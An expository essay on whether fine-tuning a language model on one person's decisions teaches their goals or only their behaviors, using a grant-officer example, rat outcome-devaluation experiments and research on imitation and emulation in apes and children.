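# Does fine-tuning on a person's outputs teach their goals or only their behaviors?

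## The question, the terms and a worked case

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These can all be one person's work, such as a columnist's articles, a doctor's notes or an official's decisions. The model then tends to write or choose much as that person did, but it is less clear whether it has learned the person's goals or only their behavior. It might pursue the same goals, and so choose differently when circumstances change, as the person would have done, or it might keep repeating what the person did even where that no longer serves those goals. Psychologists who study apes and children make much the same distinction between copying an action and either copying its result or adopting the goal behind it.

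One answer is that fine-tuning teaches only the behavior. Verma (2026) takes a similar view in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, writing that fine-tuning on examples "teaches form" and that judgment comes from a different kind of training, in which a program checks and scores each answer. That may be right, but it isn't obvious, because a language model has already had a lot of training before anyone fine-tunes it.

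### How a language model is trained

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which can be one token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing". Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these:

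π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In pretraining, the first stage, an optimizer starts with random values for the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and adjusts them to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next in a document. Meta trained Llama 3 this way on more than 15 trillion tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 128,000. Nobody labels or rates the documents, but a model can predict them well only by learning their regularities, and in documents about people, some of those regularities involve purposes. For example, a story about a woman who wants to catch a train continues differently from one about a woman who wants to miss it.

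Supervised fine-tuning reuses this arithmetic on a much smaller set of prompts, each with an expert's response. Zeng and colleagues use the toy example of a question about the capital of the US, with "Washington, DC" as the response. For each pair, the loss (the number that training reduces) is

loss = −log π(y | x)

and the optimizer lowers its average over all the pairs. A response to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69. At 0.99 the cost is about 0.01. The response is the only thing about the expert that enters the formula. The expert's reasons stay out of it, unless the expert wrote them down as part of the response.

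### Fine-tuning as behavioral cloning

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, applies it to robots and virtual characters, whose actions might be steering angles or moves in one of four directions. A language model is also a policy, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. A person's decisions are easier to describe in larger units, with the set of applications on the desk as the situation and the choice of which one to fund as the action.

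Behavioral cloning means training a policy to give high probability to the actions that a demonstrator took. In the set-up that Santana describes, a person steers a robot with a joystick while software records each situation together with the person's action. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to these pairs, which requires no information about how the person decided. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with text that a person typed, and both Zeng and colleagues and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) present it as behavioral cloning. The text can record choices as well as prose, since a prompt can list the options and the response can name the one taken.

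Some reinforcement learning methods weight each action by how much better it is than the average action in that situation. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows that supervised fine-tuning amounts to fixing that weight at 1 for every recorded token, so a person's shrewdest and laziest decisions count the same.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the danger with a robot that has to drive across a city as fast as possible and can learn from an expert's routes. Cloning produces behavior such as turning right at a particular intersection, and it can fail at any intersection the expert never visited. They describe an alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what made the expert's behavior good. The robot might learn that the expert's routes favored higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and then pick new routes by that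 standard.

The example is convincing for a policy that starts with no information about cities, but less so for a language model. Pretraining text describes many people who take the fast road because they are in a hurry, so training on one driver's turns could raise the probability of everything such a driver would do, including at new intersections. The loss neither requires this nor rules it out. We can only find out whether it happens by observing what fine-tuned models choose, and we need exact terms to judge those choices.

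### Goals, values and habits

A goal is an outcome that an agent's choices tend to bring about even when the means must change. Psychologists often require more. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behavior, cites Austin and Vancouver, who define goals as internal representations of desired states, and Heyes and Dickinson, who require evidence both that the agent knows how its behavior relates to the outcome and that it wants the outcome. *GOALIATH* suggests that these basic definitions include more theory than they need. The plainer definition above suits language models because a tester can check whether a model's choices keep producing the same outcome without first settling whether the model wants anything.

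The end is what an action is for, and the means is how the agent achieves it. A value is a lasting standard by which a person ranks outcomes, and particular goals follow from it. Someone who holds that every child's life counts equally may take on the goal of saving as many as possible with this year's grant budget. In another job, the same value would lead to a different goal. So a model could acquire a goal without the value. It might reliably pick the program that saves the most lives per dollar but not show the same concern when a user asks it about road safety.

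A habit is a response that a situation triggers without any evaluation of the consequences. Habits form when an action has repeatedly been rewarded, so they are easy to mistake for goals. As long as the surroundings stay the same, the habit and the goal lead to the same behavior.

### The grant officer

Suppose a grant officer at a foundation has chosen among competing health programs 200 times. The officer funded clinics every time because they were the cheapest way to save children's lives. The record lists the options, the costs and the choice, but no reasons. The foundation fine-tunes a language model on this record. Then the price of bed nets falls, and nets now save more children per dollar than clinics do.

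The officer would switch to nets. The model might not, because at least three accounts fit the record it learned from. The first is that the officer followed a rule of funding clinics. The second, which is true, is that the officer's goal was to save the most lives per dollar. The third is that the officer's goal was to please a board that likes clinics.

Real funders sometimes leave records that reveal more about their goals. GiveWell (2026), a nonprofit that directs donations to programs it judges cost-effective, reports that over nineteen years it has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention, including more than $600 million for insecticide-treated nets and more than $500 million for preventive medicine for young children. When malaria vaccines appeared, GiveWell also supported those where it estimated they would be highly cost-effective. It applies the same standard across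 such decisions. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a page on a December 2024 grant for nets in four African countries, puts the grant at roughly 9 to 19 times the cost-effectiveness of handing out cash, against a funding bar of 8 times. "Fund nets" can't explain a record like this, because GiveWell supports different kinds of programs by the same standard. GiveWell also publishes its reasons, while the grant officer's record contains neither a similar variety of programs nor any stated reasons.

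The obvious test of the fine-tuned model is to keep 50 of the 200 decisions out of the training data and see whether the model makes the same ones, but this can't show whether it learned to follow the rule, to save lives or to please the board. A model that learned any of these would match all 50, because in each case the clinic was the usual choice, the cheapest way to save a life and the board's favorite. Testing it on another 500 decisions from the same years would add nothing. A low loss wouldn't help either, since a policy that gives clinics a high probability in all 200 recorded cases may give them any probability once nets are cheaper.

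The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a further complication in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), writing about animals: "Behaviour shows what the animal wants only if we know what it thinks." The converse also holds. A grant officer who cares only about saving lives, but who hasn't heard about the price of nets, will keep funding clinics. From outside, that officer looks just like one who follows the rule.

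### Three tests

A diagnostic situation is a case in which rival accounts of a person's behavior predict different choices. A tester can build one in three ways. The first is to change the available means, as the fall in the price of nets does. The second is to block the usual route, for instance by supposing that the government has stopped licensing new clinics. The third is to make the usual result worthless, for instance by supposing that the money still buys a clinic but a new public hospital now treats the same children for free, so the clinic saves no additional lives. The table below shows what each account predicts, assuming that nets are the next-best way to save lives and that, after clinics, the board most likes to fund school buildings.

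| Situation | Rule: fund clinics | Goal: most lives per dollar | Goal: please the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 recorded cases | Clinics | Clinics | Clinics |
| Nets become cheaper per life saved | Clinics | Nets | Clinics |
| No new clinics allowed | No answer | Nets | School buildings |
| Clinics get built but save nobody | Clinics | Nets | Clinics |
| The board turns against clinics, which are still the cheapest way to save lives | Clinics | Clinics | School buildings |

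The price change distinguishes the life-saving goal from the other two accounts, but a tester who saw the model stay with clinics would not know whether it had learned a habit or the wrong goal. The last row distinguishes those two. It is also a test of the third kind, applied to a different result. An officer who wants to please the board chooses clinics to get its approval, and clinics no longer get it.

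Researchers run similar tests on animals in the laboratory. *The three principles of action*, a paper on how rats evaluate actions, describes two. Experimenters can devalue the food that a lever produces, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, or they can change what the lever does, so that pressing it prevents food from coming. In both cases, a rat that presses to get the food stops, while one that presses out of habit continues.

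One diagnostic choice is weak evidence, though. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), an essay on attributing beliefs to animals, calls one-off cases uninterpretable and recommends looking at behavior across a whole class of circumstances. If the model recommends nets once, it may only be responding to the word "cheaper" in the prompt. It would be much harder to explain the choice that way if the model also recommended vaccines when those saved the most lives per dollar, went back to clinics when their price dropped, and passed over a bargain that saved nobody.

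### Making the result worthless: the rat experiments

The model for the third test is a pair of experiments on rats. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. The rats received the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the second. The experimenters then taught one group an aversion to the food earned by pressing and the control group an aversion to the other food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, add that in these experiments the lever earned sucrose pellets, and that the aversion to them came from several pairings with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes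 rats ill.

Then the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food, which psychologists call an extinction test. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food the lever had produced pressed less than the controls.

The design rules out two other explanations. A general aftereffect of the treatment can't account for the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were comparably strong. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, because no pellets arrived. They must have linked the lever with that particular food during training and then acted on the food's new value. If the pressing had been pure habit, making the pellets aversive would not have changed it. The rats pressed less but did not stop, so habit may still have accounted for some of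 the remaining presses.

The rat is tested without food, and a language model needs an equivalent test. The prompt states the new facts about clinics, and the model gets no corrected examples. Training it on a few decisions in favor of nets would be like letting the rat taste the spoiled pellets at the lever. The model might then choose nets, but nobody could tell whether it had learned to do so from the original record.

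Later work shows how the test can mislead. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which rats fell ill only once after earning sucrose. Those rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. The experimenters' interpretation was that the other rats had not yet learned that it was now unpleasant. The result can also depend on which action the experimenter measures. In the 2005 study, 16 thirsty rats learned to earn sucrose by performing two actions in sequence. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. In extinction, rats that had fallen ill straight after the sucrose session performed the second action less than rats that had fallen ill six hours later, but performed the first action just as much.

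In tests on people, the outcome may not really have lost its value. In several earlier studies, participants kept pressing a key for a food they had just eaten their fill of, and some researchers concluded that they had formed habits after a single day of practice. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar task with money, in which the devalued outcome cost participants money instead of earning it. Most of the 107 people in the main analysis behaved as if pursuing a goal, whether they had trained for one day or three. Apparent habits were more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including those who had misunderstood the instructions.

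A fine-tuned model can fail the third test for the same uninteresting reason. If it recommends another clinic after the prompt has explained that clinics no longer save anyone, the explanation may have had no effect on its output. A tester can check by separately asking the model which program now saves the most lives per dollar. If it answers "nets" and still recommends the clinic, missing information probably doesn't explain the failure, and the tester still has to distinguish between the rule and the board as explanations.

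## Copying actions, results and goals in apes and children

The rats in the devaluation experiments learned from the results of their own lever presses. A fine-tuned model learns from a record of someone else's choices, so it is more like a child watching an adult open a jar. The child may copy the adult's hand movements or open the jar another way. It may also work out what the adult was trying to do, even if the lid never came off. Psychologists have tried for decades to distinguish these kinds of learning, mostly by giving apes and young children the same puzzles, and their experiments show how easy it is to mistake one for another.

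### Where the terms came from

In 1896 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan distinguished reproducing another animal's actions from reproducing their results, although people call both imitation. In 1989 the child psychologist David Wood used the word "emulation" for reproducing results. He had noticed that children often reach the same end as an adult by means nobody has shown them.

In 1987, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues let young chimpanzees watch a trained one use a two-step technique to pull in out-of-reach food with a T-shaped tool. Carpenter and Call recount in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes* that the observers learned to use the tool, while chimpanzees that had seen no demonstration did not. But the observers never copied the two steps. Tomasello's explanation was that they had learned from watching what the tool could do, and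 in 1990 he applied the term "emulation" to this kind of learning.

Whiten and Ham, in a 1992 review of research on animal imitation, used the term "goal emulation" for reproducing a demonstrator's end result by one's own method. Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, explain that a goal emulator also understands that the demonstrator was aiming at that result. Tomasello's explanation of his chimpanzees' behavior didn't require them to understand the demonstrator's aim. According to *The direct perception hypothesis*, a 2014 paper on how people perceive intentions, psychologists still disagree about whether emulation involves understanding goals.

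### What a child can learn from a jar

In *Cultural learning*, Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993) use the example of a jar to distinguish emulation from mimicking. In emulation, an infant sees an adult open the jar, learns that the jar can be opened, and then opens it in its own way. An infant who is mimicking makes the same twisting motions as its mother but doesn't press on the lid, because it doesn't know that the point is to open the jar.

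Carpenter and Call sort such cases by what the observer copies, which may be the demonstrator's action, its result, the goal behind it or some combination. The table uses their scheme and adds affordance learning, or learning what an object can do or what a person can do with it.

| Term | What the observer takes from the demonstration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | The action | The child twists its hands on the lid, with no idea why |
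| Imitation, in the strict sense | The action, the result and the goal | The child twists the lid as the adult did, in order to open the jar |
| Result emulation | The result | The child has seen the jar come open and pries its own lid off |
| Goal emulation | The goal | The adult struggles with the lid and gives up, and the child pries it off |
| Affordance learning | A fact about the object | The child learns that lids come off, and later opens a paint tin |

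Many researchers use "imitation" more loosely, to mean copying any part of an action's form, whether or not the observer understands its purpose. Affordance learning is also hard to separate from result emulation, since a child who has learned that lids come off will probably open the jar. One way to distinguish them is to test whether the child can use the same fact in a different task.

It is only partly right to say, as people sometimes do, that imitation copies behavior and emulation copies goals. An emulator in Tomasello's sense can see food slide within reach and try to make the same thing happen without knowing that the demonstrator wanted anything. Strict imitation does require understanding the demonstrator's intention. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner argue that a child who didn't understand it couldn't know which parts of the adult's behavior matter, such as whether a toy airplane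 has to be thrown overhand. So a learner that copies the demonstrator's method faithfully may understand much more about the demonstrator than one that ignores it.

The same confusion could arise with the grant officer. If the government stopped licensing new clinics, a model that had learned to reproduce the officer's usual result would look for another way to get clinics, perhaps by paying to reopen closed ones. The model would be flexible about means and would even have a goal, but it would not share the officer's goal of saving lives.

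### The rake and the tube

Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello (1993), in *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children a rake-like tool and placed something desirable out of their reach. The rake worked better on its edge. As Carpenter and Call describe the design, one group watched a person flip the rake onto its edge and then pull, while the other watched the person pull a rake that was already on its edge. If observers copy the method, the first group should flip the rake more often than the second.

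The children copied their demonstrator, even when this made them less efficient. The chimpanzees behaved the same way whichever demonstration they had seen, but both groups did better than chimpanzees that had seen none. The researchers concluded that the chimpanzees had attended to how the task worked and to the result, while the children had attended to the demonstrator's method. Call and Tomasello ran a similar test on 16 orangutans in *The social learning of tool use by orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus)* (1994). Eight orangutans watched each demonstration, and the two groups again behaved identically.

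One objection is that the apes could see the food, the tool and the platform, so they could work out the rest by trial and error and had little reason to watch closely. In 1995, Call and Tomasello tried to remove that possibility by using an opaque box with a rod sticking out. Pulling, pushing or rotating the rod, or some combination, released a reward, and nobody could tell which by looking at the box. Children aged three and four copied the demonstrator, but none of the orangutans consistently did better than chance. Many of them stuck to a favorite movement.

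In all these experiments the observers saw the action and its result together. In 2005 Carpenter and Call, working with Tomasello, separated them. They used a tube that could come open in two ways, either by breaking in the middle or by losing the caps at its ends. Chimpanzees watched a chimpanzee demonstrator and children watched a human one, under four conditions:

- In the full demonstration, they saw the demonstrator open the tube.
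- In the action-only condition, the demonstrator went through the motions but the tube stayed shut.
- In the end-state condition, they saw no actions and simply found a tube that was already open.
- In the baseline condition, they got no information about how to open it.

The experimenters scored whether each subject opened the tube, whether they opened it in the same place as the demonstrator and whether they used the same actions. The chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results, while the children often reproduced the actions.

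In the action-only condition, watching someone strain at a tube also reveals what they are trying to do and that the tube doesn't open that way. After watching a failed attempt, the chimpanzees tried a different action. They may have understood the goal and chosen a better way to reach it, or they may only have learned that this part of the tube doesn't open. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

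The grant officer's record is a purer action-only demonstration because it contains nothing about what happened to any child afterwards. A learner that relied on results, as these chimpanzees mostly did, would find little in it to copy, but behavioral cloning needs only the actions.

### Completing what an adult failed to do

An observer that achieves what a demonstrator tried and failed to do can't be copying a result, because there was none to see. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested for this in 40 children aged 18 months, in four groups of ten. He had five objects specially built so that no child could have played with them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. Another was a box with a button that a child could press with a small stick to sound a buzzer.

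One group saw an adult complete the intended act with each object, three times in about 20 seconds. Another group saw the adult try and fail three times. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell, then the other, and the stick came down to the left of the button, to the right of it and above it. He gave no sign of failure in his words or his face. One control group saw no demonstration, and a second watched the adult handle the objects without completing or attempting the act. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

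The children who had seen the adult only fail completed the acts as often as those who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than the control groups. Meltzoff then built a mechanical device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled, and slipped off as the adult's hand had. Children who watched the device pulled the dumbbell apart less often than those who had watched the person. He concluded that children of this age see goals behind people's actions but not behind a machine's movements.

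Huang and colleagues noticed that a failed attempt also shows a child a good deal about the objects, so this behavior may only look like goal emulation. In one failed attempt, a string of beads crossed the rim of a cylinder before falling outside it. In the control demonstration, the beads fell beside the cylinder without touching it. A child who sees the beads touch the rim might think of putting them in without considering what the adult wanted.

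To test this, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2002 with 40 infants of about 19 months and copies of the same objects. They added a group that saw each object before and after the act, but a screen hid the act itself. A second experiment added another group that saw the important parts of the objects touching, but neither a success nor a failure. Over the full 20 seconds, the infants in both new groups completed as many acts as those who had watched the adult fail or succeed. Infants who had seen the full demonstration did better only when the experimenters counted just the first thing each infant did.

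That shows that infants can pass Meltzoff's test without reading intentions, not that they can't read them. Meltzoff's pincers are still some evidence that they do, since the device moved the same dumbbell in the same way, though a strange machine might put a child off for other reasons. Huang and colleagues also report that when Bellagamba and Tomasello repeated the test in 1999, 18-month-olds completed the failed acts but 12-month-olds seldom did.

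The same problem arises when testing a fine-tuned model. If the model recommends nets once clinics are impossible, it may have learned what the officer wanted, or the facts in the prompt may make nets so obvious a choice that any competent model would recommend them. The natural control is the same model before fine-tuning. If the original model also recommends nets, the test gives little evidence about what the fine-tuned model learned from the officer's record.

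Chimpanzees have given mixed results when tested on whether they finish what a person tried and failed to do. In one test from 2000, they rarely opened the boxes even after a successful demonstration, so their response to failed ones could reveal little. Tomasello and Carpenter had more success in 2005 with three chimpanzees raised by humans in a nursery. These chimpanzees completed the unfinished acts more often than in a control condition. They also copied a person's deliberate actions more often than accidental ones, as children do from about 14 months when an adult marks the difference by saying "There!" or "Woops!". But when the experimenter did something in an odd way, such as pushing a light panel with a fist, they reproduced the result without the odd method. They seemed to pick up the person's goal more readily than the method, but we can't conclude much about chimpanzees in general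 from three raised by humans.

### Objects that move by themselves

Another way to separate actions from results is to remove the demonstrator. In a ghost condition, the experimenter makes an object move with no visible agent. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, a 2020 study of nut cracking, used clear fishing line that ran from a hammer through the mesh of an enclosure. Someone could use the line to raise the hammer and drop it on a nut, but a keeper had to steady the hammer first.

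A ghost display, in which an object moves by itself, should be enough for an observer who needs to see only the result, but it gives an observer who copies bodily movements nothing to copy. *The Ghosts in the Computer* reports that some children as young as 17 months learn from such displays, reproducing what they saw the object do. In an experiment with a swing door that could be pushed or pulled open, two-year-olds matched the direction in which it had moved by itself. Great apes opened the door but didn't match the direction, whether the door had moved by itself or a live demonstrator had opened it.

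Chimpanzees did worse in another experiment, described in *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* (2019). The device gave out food if an animal either lifted or poked part of it. The chimpanzees learned only after watching another chimpanzee that already knew how, not from a ghost display, in which the part moved without an animal touching it. If chimpanzees are emulators, meaning that they learn from results, they should have learned from the ghost display. Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009), in *Emulation, Imitation, Over-imitation and the Scope of Culture for Child and Chimpanzee*, cite such failures to argue against the view that children imitate and chimpanzees emulate.

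But an animal can need a demonstrator to learn a task without copying the demonstrator's movements. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* (Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues, 2014) shows this in parrots. A male called Figaro had invented a way of raking in nuts with a stick, and six other cockatoos watched him do it. Another six watched the stick move without a bird holding it, driven by magnets under the table. In later sessions, they watched magnets move the nut to Figaro, who ate it. None of the twelve had used a tool successfully before the experiment.

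All three males that watched Figaro learned to get the nut with a stick. The three females in that group didn't, and neither did any of the six birds in the ghost conditions. Figaro raked the nut, adjusting the tip of the stick as the nut moved, but the successful males kept the stick on the ground and flicked the nut out sideways. So these birds learned only from a live demonstrator, and they learned the result rather than his technique. The study is small, with only three successes, but it shows that an animal that fails to learn from a ghost condition isn't necessarily an imitator.

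One possible reason, given in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* (2010), is that a ghost condition removes the company of another animal and any sign of a goal, as well as the action. In that study's task, a chimpanzee has to spit water into a tube until a peanut floats within reach. Some chimpanzees saw a person pour water in from a bottle, a different action with the same result, and this was enough to help them solve the problem. The macaque study suggests another reason, that the animals in earlier ghost experiments may not have connected what they saw with a reward for themselves. Its own monkeys did learn from a computer's choices when those choices determined whether they got a reward.

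### Do apes imitate after all?

Besides the ghost experiments, Whiten and colleagues rely on diffusion experiments, in which researchers teach one chimpanzee a way of getting food and then watch whether it spreads through the animal's group. If two groups start with different methods and each keeps its own, the animals must be learning from one another. Whiten and colleagues take these experiments to show that chimpanzees have a significant capacity to copy local traditions, which emulation was supposed to make difficult. They also argue that children imitate more than psychologists have thought, since children will copy even steps that do nothing toward the result.

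Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010), in *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, accept that behavior spreads in this way but doubt that it spreads by imitation. Most diffusion experiments let the animals see the actions and the results together. In some, a chimpanzee might have learned only which part of a box to work on and supplied the movements itself. Tomasello had raised a similar doubt about an experiment in which chimpanzees removed the bolts from a box by twisting or pulling, depending on what they had seen. The chimpanzees could have learned only that the bolts twist.

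Better evidence for copying actions comes from gestures, which leave no result behind. Researchers have trained apes to copy gestures on command, in a "do this" game. Carpenter and Call report that two young chimpanzees reproduced about a third of a set of new actions after several weeks of training. An orangutan called Chantek also did well, although he raised his whole arm when the experimenter raised an index finger. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*, a 2018 review, describes a young chimpanzee that acted out the movements of an older one as it watched it crack nuts, sometimes almost in time with it, with no hammer or nut of its own. This observation is suggestive because it's hard to see how the behavior could be emulation.

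So at least some apes can copy actions, but a single puzzle is a poor way to test whether they usually do. Tennie and colleagues point out that apes may ignore the demonstration if a puzzle is too easy, and may be unable to use it if the puzzle is too hard. They therefore used two sets of four boxes, each of which could be opened in two ways, and tested 74 two-year-olds and 36 great apes, including 21 chimpanzees. The children showed evidence of copying actions, goals and results on their first trial. The apes showed some copying too, but only when the researchers averaged over all the trials. This is probably the fairest comparison among these studies, and it shows a large but not absolute difference between children and apes.

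More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, criticizes Tomasello's wider theory of what makes humans different but accepts that there is no good evidence of apes copying actions they can see are irrelevant. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, a 2025 commentary, describes the difference as one of degree. On its account, apes watching a tool user attend mainly to how the tool acts on its surroundings, then work out for themselves how to grip it or strike with it. Humans also do some of this but copy technique more carefully.

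The difference between apes and children may partly reflect what apes are inclined to do rather than what they can do. Tennie and colleagues raise this possibility because apes that rarely copy actions unprompted can learn to do so on command. Carpenter and Call object to labeling a whole species as imitators or emulators, since the same animal may attend to actions in one task and results in another, or switch between them with practice. Similarly, a language model might repeat the grant officer's usual choice when the prompt looks like the old record, but choose by lives saved per dollar when the prompt spells out the costs.

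## Why children sometimes skip and sometimes copy needless actions

The children in the rake experiment copied an adult's method even when it made them less efficient. At other times, children leave out part of what they saw and go straight for the result. Which parts they copy may show what they think the adult was trying to do, and psychologists have based several experiments on that idea.

### Turning on a lamp with the forehead

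In 1988 Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who leaned forward and switched on a light-box by touching it with their forehead. A week later, 8 of the 12 infants did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. None of the infants in the control groups tried it.

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the experiment in 2002 to find out why infants would copy such an awkward action. This time, the adult pretended to be cold and wrapped a blanket around her shoulders before turning on the lamp with her forehead. In one condition she left her hands free on the table, and in the other she used both hands to hold the blanket closed. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands copied the forehead action, compared with 21% of those who had seen her with occupied hands.

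The researchers called this rational imitation. If the adult uses her head because the blanket occupies her hands, an infant with free hands can simply press the lamp by hand. If her hands are free, she has chosen not to use the easier method, so the infant concludes that using the head must have some advantage.

Király, Csibra and Gergely, in *Beyond rational imitation*, describe how an observer who assumes that people act efficiently can work out the goal, the action or the constraints of the situation from the other two. An odd action therefore reveals a special goal only if the observer knows what else the person could have done. For example, the head touch is little evidence of a special goal if the adult had no other way to reach the lamp.

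### A mouse, a house and some dots

In two other experiments, children copied a movement in one setting and skipped it in another. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (2005), Carpenter, Call and Tomasello had an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. Some infants saw the mouse end up in a toy house, and they usually just put it in the house and ignored the hopping. When there was no house, infants copied the hopping and the sounds. They probably saw the hopping as a way of getting to the house when there was one, and as the goal itself when there wasn't.

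Bekkering, Wohlschläger and Gattis had found something similar in preschool children in 2000. An experimenter sat facing each child and reached for one of two dots on a table, or for one ear or the other. The children reached for the correct dot or ear but preferred to use the hand on the same side as the target, even when the experimenter had reached across their body. This preference disappeared when the experimenter only ever touched one ear, or made the same movements with no dots on the table. The researchers proposed that children give priority to the goal, here the object touched, and that they pay more attention to the choice of hand when there is no choice of object to copy.

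### Do infants really reason this way?

Király and colleagues, two of whom proposed the original explanation of the head touch, admit that it has a logical weakness. It treats infants as rational both when they copy an adult whose hands are free and when they don't copy one whose hands are occupied, so it's hard to see what result would count against it. The infants also didn't think the head was the only way to work the lamp, since all of them used their hands too.

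Király and colleagues now think that teaching is an important part of the explanation. In their view, infants expect to learn something new when an adult makes eye contact and calls them by name, even if they can't see the reason for it. In a new experiment, some infants watched an adult who addressed them this way, while others saw the same actions from about two meters away as the adult ignored them. Only the first group copied the head touch more when the adult's hands were free. In a second experiment, the adult addressed the infants but stopped just short of the lamp, which stayed dark, and only 1 infant in 14 copied her. Teaching signals were apparently not enough unless the action also achieved something.

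The infants who did copy were not very exact. Of the 28 who used their heads in the first experiment, only 3 touched the lamp with the forehead. Others used the mouth, nose or cheek, or leaned close without touching it. Király and colleagues conclude that these infants had adopted "touch it with the head" as a subgoal of lighting the lamp. If so, even this famous example of imitation is partly emulation.

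Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2011, based on what infants' bodies can do. An infant who leans over a lamp usually puts both hands on the table for balance. The adult with free hands also put her hands on the table, so the infants could match her movement to one of their own. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) describe how Paulus's team tested this. Infants copied often when the adult rested her hands on two balls on the table, and less often when she held her empty hands in the air. The rational account would suggest the opposite, since she could have pressed the lamp with her empty hands. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply that other explanations also fit results from this line of research.

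Another explanation is that an adult wrapped in a blanket is a strange sight, and infants who stare at the blanket may miss what she does with her head. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) let some infants get used to the blanket first, by having the adult wear it during a five-minute warm-up while she played ball with her feet. This made it even more obvious that her hands were unavailable, so on the rational account few infants should have used their heads, but 11 of 15 did. This is probably the best evidence against the rational account. A second test, which used red smileys on the table to distract infants from an adult with free hands, had a less clear result. Copying fell to 8 of 15, which did not differ significantly from either original condition.

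But attention doesn't easily explain why the effect disappeared when the adult ignored the infants, because those infants saw the same blanket and watched for about as long.

Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, argues that infants lack the abilities the rational account requires. Infants can't notice that an adult has passed up an easier method unless they know what the adult can do. Yet even children of two and a half had trouble choosing the right helper, such as a tall person rather than a short one to get something from a high cupboard. The objection is fair, but picking a helper may be harder than noticing that someone's hands are busy.

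Most replications, including some with 12-month-olds, have found the original difference between free and occupied hands. Heimann and colleagues did not find it in 63 children tested in a laboratory, at home or at day care. The table shows how many infants used their heads in each experiment.

| Experiment | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| The original, 2002 | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
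| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues, blanket already familiar | Not tested | 11 of 15 |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Király and colleagues, adult ignores the infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 |

Heimann's study may have failed to find the effect because the children didn't understand why the experimenter had covered her hands. She never shivered or said she was cold. But an earlier study found the effect in 12-month-olds without such remarks, when the adult's hands were tied to the table.

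The difference is probably real when experimenters follow the original procedure closely, but nobody has shown that reasoning about alternatives causes it. The groups are also small. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication across many laboratories, found evidence against another well-known result, that infants prefer characters who help others. The head-touch result may also fail to replicate in a study that large.

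### Copying steps that visibly do nothing

Older children often copy actions that they can see are useless. For *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) built two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. A demonstrator first removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed a tool into the hole beneath, where it only hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward. Only the actions at the front were needed to get the reward, but an observer could see this only with the clear box.

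The 12 young chimpanzees copied both parts of the demonstration with the opaque box, when they couldn't see how it worked. With the clear box, they skipped the actions at the top and went for the reward. Some used the clear box first and others the opaque one, so the order couldn't explain the difference. Children aged three and four copied the useless actions with both boxes.

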